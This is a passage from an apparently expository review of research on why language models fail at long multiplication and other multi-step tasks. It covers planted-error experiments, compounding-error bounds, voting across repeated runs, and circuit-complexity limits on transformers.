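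Every training solution ends with a nearly solved board, so Bhatia's model had trained on many of them. It still failed when such a board came at the beginning of the text. Whether a computation is familiar to a model therefore depends on where it appears as well as on its content. Training on a million solutions was enough for the model to solve almost any well-scrambled board, which shows how far a model can generalize among familiar kinds of problems.

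### Right answers after wrong steps

Dziri and colleagues tested a model on products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size left out of its scratchpad training. Among the correct final answers, 82.3% came after at least one error in the written steps. If the model had been following the procedure, an error should usually have made the final answer wrong.

The percentage is a poor measure of how often models reach a right answer despite an error, because it leaves out every wrong answer. Suppose a model makes an error in its steps on 980 of 1,000 problems and still gets 93 of those 980 right. If it also gets the 20 error-free problems right, 93 of its 113 solutions with correct answers, or 82.3%, contain an error. Yet more than 90% of all the solutions with an error end in a wrong answer. These numbers are invented, but they show that the percentage can be high even if the steps usually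 affect the answer.

The marking also treated any value missing from the reference graph as incorrect, so a valid but different step could count as an error.

Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorized many products, because multiplication questions and their answers are common in general training text while the intermediate steps are rare. Memorization probably explains some of the correct answers but is unlikely to explain all of them. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 could solve 28% of the 810,000 products of this size, which would have required memorizing roughly 227,000 of them if it relied on memory alone.

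The written steps may also have had little influence on the answer. To test this, researchers plant an error in a solution and see whether the model carries it forward. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Gemma-2-9B ignored the planted error and still reached the right answer in 94.5% of cases. It openly corrected the error in 1.6% and carried it into a wrong answer in 3.9%.

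The written steps mattered much more on harder problems. Across a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 40.9% of planted errors led to wrong answers. For numerical errors planted in that set's multi-step arithmetic, the figure was 64.5%. Multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number was hard for GPT-3, so its written steps probably had some influence on most of its answers, even if they had little influence on those that came out right despite an error.

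Models also vary widely in how they handle such errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave thirteen models the beginnings of GSM8K solutions, each containing a false calculation. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B. It fell only from 99% to 92% for GPT 5.2, and did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one problem, the planted step gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake and continued with 33, while Mistral Large recalculated the value without mentioning which step was wrong. In a different problem, GPT-4o mini accepted 42 + 14 = 54 and based its answer on it.

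The small models' losses conflict with the 94.5% that Jia and Mu found on the same collection of problems. Jia and Mu's model was larger than the two that lost most, and it continued its own solutions to problems it had already solved. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used the collection's solutions instead. Models may recover a line of reasoning more easily when they produced it themselves.

A model may also compute the answer internally without writing the computation down. The small transformer that Bai and colleagues analyzed did this for four-digit products, so it is possible in principle. Researchers can look for such computation with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value from a network's activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses probes on three-digit additions such as 652 + 185 to look separately for the answer the model is about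 to give and the true answer. If a probe could read the true answer while a model wrote a wrong step, that would support the idea of a separate, unwritten computation. Dziri and colleagues could not run this test on GPT-3 because they had no access to its activations.

We therefore can't tell from the 82.3% figure which of these explanations is right, and different explanations may hold for different answers. But the figure does show that a correct answer below a worked solution is poor evidence that the model used that solution.

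### Training sets with deliberate gaps

The idea of subgraph matching was also vague originally. Gallagher asks what kind of approximate matching it involves, and why changing how models represent digit positions helps them add much longer numbers but helps less with multiplication. Experiments that train models from scratch can make the idea more precise, because the researchers know everything the model has seen.

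*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers an exact definition of pattern matching. A task might have three input symbols, where one function combines the first two into an intermediate value and another combines that value with the third to give the answer. If the pairs AB and CD produce the same intermediate value, swapping one for the other never changes the answer.

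A model that sees only questions and answers can still learn that two pairs of inputs are interchangeable. If ABX and CDX have the same answer in training, this is evidence that AB can be swapped for CD. The model can then answer CDY, which it has never seen, if training included ABY. The coverage of a training set is every input the model can reach from a training example through such swaps. A stricter definition allows a swap only if the two pairs have given the same answer in at least k different contexts, where the X shared by ABX and CDX is one context.

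The researchers filled both functions with random values for 50 symbols, so no other regularity could help. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2 model. Its accuracy on test items outside the coverage stayed at chance, 1 in 50, however long the training lasted. It learned items inside the coverage sooner and more reliably when more contexts supported the swap. Because the values were random, frequent fragments were not easier than rare ones. This rules out the common cause that weakens Dziri and colleagues' frequency analysis, though in a much simpler task.

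In practice, the model needed more than a single supporting context. With 5,000 training examples, the coverage already included every test item built from familiar steps, but the model needed about 20,000 to answer them all. Doubling the number of symbols multiplied the examples needed by about 4.8 for two steps in sequence and about 6 for three. Writing out the intermediate values reduced the factor for three steps to about 3.4, so a chain of thought reduced the number of examples that deeper problems required but did not remove the need for coverage.

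The model had more trouble when one input affected the answer by two routes. In one version of the task, the second symbol helped determine the intermediate value and was also used directly in the final step. AB and CD could then give the same intermediate value but different answers, because B and D also affected the final step. The model did not learn this version reliably even after seeing 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. Extremely long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network stored a separate form of each intermediate value for each second symbol. Long multiplication may cause similar difficulties because it also uses its inputs repeatedly. In 7 × 49, for example, the 7 contributes to both 63 and 28.

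Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, included written steps from the start. Their models learned to apply two operations in a row to strings of letters, writing down the string after the first operation. "Rotate" moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, "shift" moves the first letter to the end, and "reverse" turns the string around. Accuracy was 100% on sequences of operations from the training set, but very different on new ones:

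| Sequences in training | Test sequence | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–reverse | Reverse–shift | 0% | 0% |

The experiment in the second row reproduces right answers after wrong steps under controlled conditions. Rotating APPL gives NCCY, and shifting that gives CCYN. Shifting first gives PPLA, and rotating that also gives CCYN. In this opposite order, the model wrote the wrong intermediate string every time but always reached the right answer, as it would if it repeated the order from training. When the two steps were shifting and reversing, whose order does affect the result, the final answers were wrong too.

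Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained their models on too little variety to support their broad conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Training on only three sequences of two operations does little to make a model learn each operation as a separate part that can follow any other. The researchers also found that fine-tuning on a tiny share of new examples, about 0.015%, quickly taught their models the missing sequences. This shows how much the models depended on which sequences their training covered, but it also suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed.

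Broader training produces a different result. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers on sequences of six functions, each a random table that replaces one letter with another. Training covered 80% of the possible sequences of a given length. Models that wrote out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on the remaining sequences, while models that gave only the final answer scored zero, even with two functions in a row.

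Answer-only models did much better when the functions were ordinary operations on text, such as sorting letters or finding the most common one. Different sequences of these operations can produce the same result. For instance, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same answer as doing the two in the opposite order. The researchers grouped sequences that behaved alike and controlled which groups appeared in training. Accuracy on new sequences was 4% when none belonged to a group from training and 70% when all of them did. The models mostly succeeded when a new sequence computed the same function as one they had seen in training.

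Models that wrote out the steps were still less accurate when functions appeared in positions or neighborhoods that were rare in training. Models trained on sequences of one length did well only near that length. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the same cause. On this account, a longer problem is harder partly because it puts familiar operations in unfamiliar places, as with the nearly solved boards in Bhatia's puzzle.

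### From small models to larger ones

Larger models still depend on coverage, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. Chang and colleagues increased their model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the amount of data needed still grew at the same rate. The larger size also made little difference when one input affected the answer by two routes. Zhao, Tan and colleagues found similar failures in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on their letter tasks.

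Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3 1B, then tested Llama 3 8B on a more realistic task, predicting the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped substantially when the training data included other programs that did the same job as the test program, but very little otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this, so the model wasn't just recognizing names. Real programs differ in many ways at once, though, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that shared functions explain the whole improvement.

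These results support a general tendency, but the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to the largest models. A model can only use matching on a random table, whereas real arithmetic has regularities that hold for every number. Chang and colleagues point out that a model could go beyond coverage by learning such a regularity, or by learning that the same operation recurs at several steps. Large models have also trained on far more varied text, which gives them greater coverage and more chances to learn general rules. None of these experiments controlled the full training data of a model larger than 3 billion parameters, so they can't establish how much the strongest models rely on matching.

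## How errors build up over many steps

Subgraph matching may explain how models solve problems that resemble their training. Dziri and colleagues add a second hypothesis for why models fail on larger problems. A model occasionally gets a step wrong, later steps use the wrong value, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. This would happen even if the model had learned the right procedure.

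### One mistake and its consequences

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4, prompted with a few worked scratchpads, and GPT-3, fine-tuned on scratchpads. They compared each value the models wrote with the corresponding value in the correct computation graph. A value is fully correct if it and everything it depends on are right and properly computed. A local error is a step computed wrongly from correct inputs, while a propagation error is a step computed correctly from wrong inputs.

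Suppose a model working out 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 56:

| Step | Correct value | Model's value | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 56 | Local error |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 28 | Fully correct |
| Last digit | 3 | 6 | Propagation error |
| Carry | 6 | 5 | Propagation error |
| 28 plus the carry | 34 | 33 | Propagation error |
| Answer | 343 | 336 | Propagation error |

If the model had added 28 and 5 and written 34, it would have made a restoration error, meaning a correct value reached through an incorrect computation.

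Nearly all values were fully correct in the first layers of the graphs, but that share fell sharply toward zero in deeper layers, where propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. The list problem and the logic puzzles also had many restoration errors, which Dziri and colleagues take as a sign of memorization. In the list problem, these errors could also come from luck, because many values have only two options, such as whether to pick a number.

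Dziri and colleagues conclude that models can perform single steps but "fail to plan and compose" several of them. The counts don't show this, because they don't measure planning. A planning failure would be, for example, leaving out a partial product or adding it without shifting it. In the example above, the model combines its steps correctly, and one mistake in recalling the multiplication table causes all five wrong values. Propagation errors will outnumber local ones whenever mistakes come early. The share of fully correct values also has to fall with depth for any model that makes mistakes, since deeper values depend on more steps.

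The categories also can't show whether models get worse at single steps as they go along. A wrong calculation from a wrong input, such as 28 + 5 = 31, fits none of the definitions. Local errors therefore include only wrong calculations from correct inputs, and few inputs in deep layers are correct. A better measure would be the share of all attempted steps that the model computed wrongly, whether or not the inputs were correct.

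### Bounds for width and depth

Dziri and colleagues also prove two upper bounds on accuracy, one for wide problems and one for deep ones.

For width, suppose a problem needs n separate steps, and each goes wrong independently with probability ε. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that chance is about 37%.

The final answer can still be right if mistakes cancel out. The two rows of 27 × 49 are 343 and 98. A model that wrote 353 and 97 instead would add 353 and 970 and get 1,323, the correct answer. Let cₙ be an upper limit on the chance that wrong results combine into a right answer. Then:

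P(right) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ + cₙ(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)

As n grows, the first term vanishes and the bound approaches cₙ. For long multiplication, Dziri and colleagues say that cₙ also shrinks toward zero as rows are added, so the chance of a right answer shrinks toward zero with it. They assume that the model adds the rows perfectly, which makes the bound higher than it would be if the model could also make mistakes in addition.

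For depth, the same step is applied n times in a row, each time to the previous result. Let sₙ be the chance that the value is right after n steps. There are two ways for this to happen. The previous value was right and the model computed the next step correctly, or the previous value was wrong and the model got back to the right one anyway. If the chance of recovery is at most c:

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

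The bound settles where another step no longer changes it. Setting sₙ and sₙ₋₁ both equal to s gives s = c/(c + ε). Each step multiplies the remaining distance to that level by 1 − ε − c, and s₁ is 1 − ε, so:

sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε))

The formula in the paper's main text omits the first term, but the appendix includes it. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the bound falls as follows:

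| Steps | Chance of success with no recovery | Upper bound with c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.09 |

Dziri and colleagues argue that c is normally much smaller than ε, because a wrong input rarely leads to the right output by luck. If errors are spread evenly over many possible values, c is roughly ε divided by the number of those values, and the bound ends close to zero.

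The paper applies the depth result to the list problem, to the logic puzzles and to multiplying a long number by a single digit. For the list problem, though, the proof requires every stored value to be right, while the final answer can be correct even if a stored value is wrong. In the list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], the best sum from the last position is 2. A model that wrote 1 there would still get 5 at the next position back, because the larger of 1 and 5 is 5, and would go on to give the correct answer. Accuracy on final answers can therefore be higher than the bound.

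### Why the bounds set no particular limit

Neither proof uses any property of transformers, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to anything that performs the steps well but imperfectly. A person who had a 1% chance of error at each step and never checked their work would also finish only about 37% of hundred-step calculations without a mistake.

The proofs also leave ε open, so they can't say at what length a given model will fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. If each step is right with probability p and nothing corrects mistakes, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is:

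H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a 50% chance of completing a task can take about 69 steps if its accuracy per step is 99%, 693 if it is 99.9% and 6,931 if it is 99.99%. The gain from 99.9% to 99.99% would be almost invisible on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

All these calculations assume that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that nobody checks the work. Independence is doubtful even when Dziri and colleagues apply the calculation to multiplication. If you multiply a fixed two-digit number by a very long one, each row is the two-digit number times a single digit, so only ten different rows are possible. A model that gets all ten right for 48 can multiply 48 by a number of any length, provided it copies the digits and adds the rows correctly.

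Dziri and colleagues state that if a model gets even one such row wrong, its accuracy tends to zero as the second number gets longer. This holds if mistakes occur at random, but not if they are confined to particular products. A model that fails only on 7 × 49, for example, would still multiply the other 89 two-digit numbers correctly, however long the second number is.

Steps can also differ in risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and that most of the risk of error is in these tokens. If every token had a 1% error rate, a 1,000-token text would almost always contain an error. If only 20 tokens had that risk, the text would have an 82% chance of containing no errors. Arbuzov and colleagues based this argument on other people's findings and did not fit it to data. The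 argument is also weak for multiplication, where nearly every digit matters and the number of risky steps grows with the problem.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues measured step accuracy over long runs with a deliberately simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and gave the new total without showing any working. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its own previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong. This scoring avoids the gap in Dziri and colleagues' categories.

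All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would not be expected to reach that point until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes of the drop in accuracy over many turns: the text was getting longer, and it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the largest ones, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed almost perfect. When the history contained errors, the large models became less accurate too, and their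 accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A plausible reason for it is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for this growth. If a step has error rate q after a correct history, and earlier errors raise the rate in proportion to k, the error rate at step t is about q(1 + k)ᵗ⁻¹. With q = 0.1% and k = 0.05, the rate would be about 1.1% at step 50 and 12.5% at step 100. These values are illustrative, since the paper did not fit the formula to measurements.

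However, self-conditioning alone can't make flawless runs rarer, because the model has no mistakes to imitate until it makes its first one. The chance of a flawless run is the product of each step's chance of being right when all earlier steps were right. Self-conditioning matters when a task allows some mistakes, lets the model correct them, or doesn't score the intermediate work where they occur. If flawless runs become rare faster than a constant error rate predicts, the cause must be something else, such as the length of the text or harder steps later on.

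Reasoning models may be less prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation, and because these models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

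*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a conflicting result. When more of the earlier items in a long answer were wrong, both ordinary and reasoning models were less likely to get the next item right. This held in most tasks, though the link was weaker when models wrote code. The evidence is weaker than that from an experiment that plants errors, because a hard problem can cause both early and late mistakes without the early ones causing the late ones.

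Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could complete in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If an error were equally likely at every step, GPT-5's error rate per step would be about 1 in 10,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 1 in 540. These counts measure length rather than depth, since 2,176 numbers could in principle be added in pairs in 12 rounds.

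### What checking can do

The depth bound already allows for checking, because c is the chance at each step of recovering from an earlier mistake for any reason. Dziri and colleagues make c small by assuming that models recover only by luck. If a model found and repaired an existing mistake half the time at each step, c would be 0.5. With a 1% error rate per step, the bound on accuracy would then settle at 0.5/0.51, or about 98%, however many steps there were.

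Models vary in how well they repair mistakes. In the planted-error tests described earlier, some recovered from almost every error and others from few. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that models rarely corrected themselves within a single answer when carrying out arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning.

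Removing a mistake from a partial solution works better than leaving it in. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models try again from a partly finished solution. They reached the right answer two to four times as often when the retained part stopped before the first error as when it included the error. This method still requires finding the error first.

Another approach is to repeat each step and take a vote. If three independent tries each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

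3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. A hundred-step calculation would then succeed about 97% of the time instead of 37%, but it would take three times as much computation.

The vote has to come after each step. Suppose a model does the whole hundred-step calculation three times and votes only on the final answers, with a 37% chance of success each time. The chance that at least two are right is only about 30%, lower than for a single attempt. With many more attempts, the right answer might still be the most common one, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other. But Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on whole answers only slightly increased the length of the tasks models could complete.

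*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting after every step to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, handled each move. The prompt gave it the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. The program kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single try is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins with a lead of k votes is:

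1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each answer is correct with probability p = 99.9% and the winning answer must lead by k = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so a task of a million steps should nearly always succeed. Without voting, its chance of success would be effectively zero. At that accuracy, requiring a lead of four votes would cut the error rate by another factor of about a thousand. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

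The run contained no errors. The error rate per step had stayed roughly constant in tests with different numbers of disks, presumably because each call began with a short prompt rather than a long history. The program around the model created these conditions by passing the position along and counting the votes. The run shows that a low error rate per step and enough repetition can be sufficient to complete a known procedure of a million steps. It doesn't show that a model could do this in one continuous answer or find the procedure itself.

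Voting depends on independent errors, and Meyerson and colleagues saw signs that their model's errors were not fully independent. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, which were more often wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the same method failed on a harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even 16 pieces per side need only 288. Most moves were easy, but on a few hard ones the models were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If each try gives the same wrong move 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

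With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces per side, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16. This pattern can arise if the model reliably gets a few steps wrong, but not if errors accumulate steadily, because the model would then do worse with 16 pieces than with 15.

Pushkin and Abbé overcame most of these failures by having the model look eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. A bad move can then lead to a contradiction that the model detects. They also combined predictions made from the current position with those made from the one before. GPT-5.2 solved all three sizes every time with this method. Different models tended to get different moves wrong, so a vote among several models might also help.

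### A smooth decline or a sudden fall

If the error rate per step is constant, accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps. This is easy to test, because doubling the number of steps should square the accuracy. A model that solves 90% of hundred-step problems should solve 81% of two-hundred-step problems and 66% of four-hundred-step ones. If it solves only 20% of the two-hundred-step problems, its error rate per step has risen.

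In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on repetitive tasks, including replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule and adding whole numbers. Accuracy fell faster than exponentially and collapsed around a characteristic length. They model accuracy as exp(−βNαᴺ⁻¹), where N is the length, β is an initial error rate and α is the factor by which errors compound. If α is 1, this is the ordinary exponential decline.

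Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a threshold instead. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to select the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. They suppose that attention is always slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up over a long text, and that the model picks a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With q = 2 it reduces to:

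accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rL²))

where L is the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks, drops steeply, and then levels off toward zero.

The three curves can agree at one length and differ widely at others. The table uses invented settings that give each of them 50% at 100 steps, with α = 1.01 in the second column and q = 2 in the third:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Compounding errors | Threshold |
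|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 81% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 2% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 0% | 4% |

Telling the three curves apart takes many trials at more than two lengths, including both short and long ones. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* found that accuracy, averaged over its models, was about 43 percentage points lower on 95-step procedures than on 5-step ones, but any of the three curves would fit those two averages.

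Raju and Netrapalli collected much more data, running about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The tasks included Dziri and colleagues' list problem, with the algorithm supplied in the prompt, and multiplying 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. The threshold formula fitted most of the results closely, whereas a constant error rate did not fit them well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. It fitted again when the prompt made the model follow one fixed method.

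They present this as an alternative to the idea that transformers can't express computations with many steps. The good fit supports a threshold of some kind, but they did not measure the noise in attention directly. A version of the formula that assumed uncorrelated noise fitted about as well, so we can't tell from the curves how the noise adds up. A separate experiment somewhat supports their explanation. When prompted to label each digit with its place value, which should make the right digits easier to select, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without the labels.

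Averaging accuracy over different problems can also make later steps look safer than earlier ones, even when the error rate never changes within any problem. Suppose half of a set of problems have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%. Overall accuracy would fall to about 46% after 100 steps but only to about 41% after 200, because the model would already have failed nearly all the harder problems by step 100.

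This confusion has affected work on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. In 2026 he concluded instead that this chance falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that the curves behind this conclusion can't establish it, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same shape.

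Repeated runs of the same task help separate the effect of difficulty from chance. If two runs of a task nearly always succeed or fail together, the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, while chance plays a larger part if outcomes vary from run to run. Zhao reanalyzed repeated runs from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. For five of the strongest models in one data release, the results pointed toward rising risk, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. To settle the question, Zhao recommends stopping the same task at several points, running each version repeatedly and planting errors in some of the runs.

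The same squaring test applies to the 2023 multiplication scores. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% on two-digit factors to 3% on four-digit factors, which require four times as many one-digit products. With a constant error rate per step, accuracy would have fallen only to about 92%. A drop to 3% would have required roughly 170 times as many steps, far more than long multiplication adds.

Accuracy fell even more sharply for the GPT-3 model fine-tuned on answers alone, from nearly perfect to 2% when problems needed only a third more one-digit products. A small, constant error rate can't account for either result. Either the error rate jumped on larger problems, or the models were never carrying out those steps. Both models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so they may not have been able to do enough computation before producing the first digit.

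## What a network can compute in one pass and what writing steps adds

A model's network has the same number of layers however large the problem is, and that number limits how much the model can work out before it writes the first digit of an answer.

In a transformer, each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers tied to its position in the text. Each layer has two steps. Attention first gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, which makes training fast. But a position can't use another position's output from the same layer, so each further exchange of results takes another layer.

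OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. The schoolbook method for multiplying 7 by an n-digit number has a depth of 2n steps, so a 12-layer network that did one step per layer could handle at most six digits. Real networks can do better, because a layer can do several small steps at once and a procedure can combine steps in pairs. But if even the shallowest computation graph for a problem keeps getting deeper as the problem grows, a single pass will eventually have too few layers.

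Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can do in sequence before it answers, and that with T written tokens it can do about T. Written steps get around the limit because each new token enters at the first layer, so a result the model has written down can go through the whole stack again.

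### Problems that fit in a single pass

Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are computation graphs that apply logic gates to bits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. In the class TC⁰, the depth is the same for every n, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its gates can take any number of inputs and test whether at least k, or at most k, of them are 1. The smaller class AC⁰ allows only AND, OR and NOT gates.

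*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that whatever a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the network stores each value with about log n bits, and that its components need very little memory. It doesn't rely on any conjecture, but the result is a limitation only if some problem of interest lies outside TC⁰. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that many do, such as simulating an arbitrary finite-state device or deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets.

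Li and colleagues showed that a single pass can't compute anything outside AC⁰ if the precision stays constant instead of growing with the input. That limit is unconditional, because AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰. TC⁰ circuits can multiply numbers of any length and decide whether a string of any length has an odd or even number of 1s (the parity problem), but AC⁰ circuits can do neither.

Dziri and colleagues state that their three tasks all belong to a class that transformers can express. The list problem shows how a long chain of steps can still fit. Let gᵢ = dpᵢ − dpᵢ₊₁ be the amount that position i adds to the best possible sum. Skipping the number adds nothing, and taking it adds aᵢ − gᵢ₊₁, so:

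gᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − gᵢ₊₁)

Working backward through [3, 2, 1, 5, 2] gives gains of 2, 3, 0, 2 and 1, which add up to 8. Since the numbers never exceed 5, each gain is a whole number from 0 to 5. A device with six states can therefore do the backward pass, and the forward pass only has to keep track of whether it took the previous number. Combining neighboring steps in pairs, as in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, would cover ten numbers in four rounds.

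The claim is less clear for logic puzzles, because Dziri and colleagues give no argument for it and solving puzzles of unlimited size may be much harder than either of the other tasks. But their puzzles had at most six houses and six attributes.

None of these theorems rules out solving a problem whose inputs are limited in size. There are only finitely many multiplications with factors of up to five digits, and a constant-depth circuit can reproduce any finite table of answers, although it may need an enormous number of gates. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, not the length at which a particular network will start to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that even for problems outside TC⁰, a transformer might easily solve small cases. The theorems therefore don't explain a collapse between three and four digits.

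### Composing one function with another

Some questions require two lookups in a row. To find the profession of John's mother, a model must first find that his mother is Helen and then that Helen is a doctor. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proved that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably if the prompt lists enough people.

Let n be the number of people, H the number of attention heads (separate attention operations that run side by side), d the number of values each head produces, and p the precision in bits. The layer must make mistakes whenever:

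H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Because an attention head computes a weighted average, Faye contributes only d sums and one total weight to each head. With H heads and p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits. She doesn't know the question is about Helen, so she would have to send her whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, and identifying one takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, some lists produce identical messages, and Xavier can't tell them apart.

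For example, a layer with 12 heads, 64 values per head and 16-bit precision can pass on 12,480 bits, so the bound applies from about 1,200 people. Peng and colleagues also show that for random lists, the error rate is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where n is the number of people and R is the shortfall in bits. With 2,000 people, the error rate is at least about 14%. This lower bound never exceeds one third, however many people are listed.

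A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first layer can find Helen and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't hold for several layers. They also prove that a single layer must write at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) steps to apply a function many times in a row. The number of applications in their proof is of the same order, so the result in effect shows that one layer can't do much better than writing down each intermediate value.

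Peng and colleagues show that a transformer with any fixed number of layers needs only about log n bits of memory to process a prompt of length n. Most theorists believe, though no one has proved, that nondeterministic guessing makes more problems solvable with that little memory. If so, transformers can't answer every question about routes through a graph in one pass. Under a related conjecture, they can't evaluate every circuit described in a prompt either.

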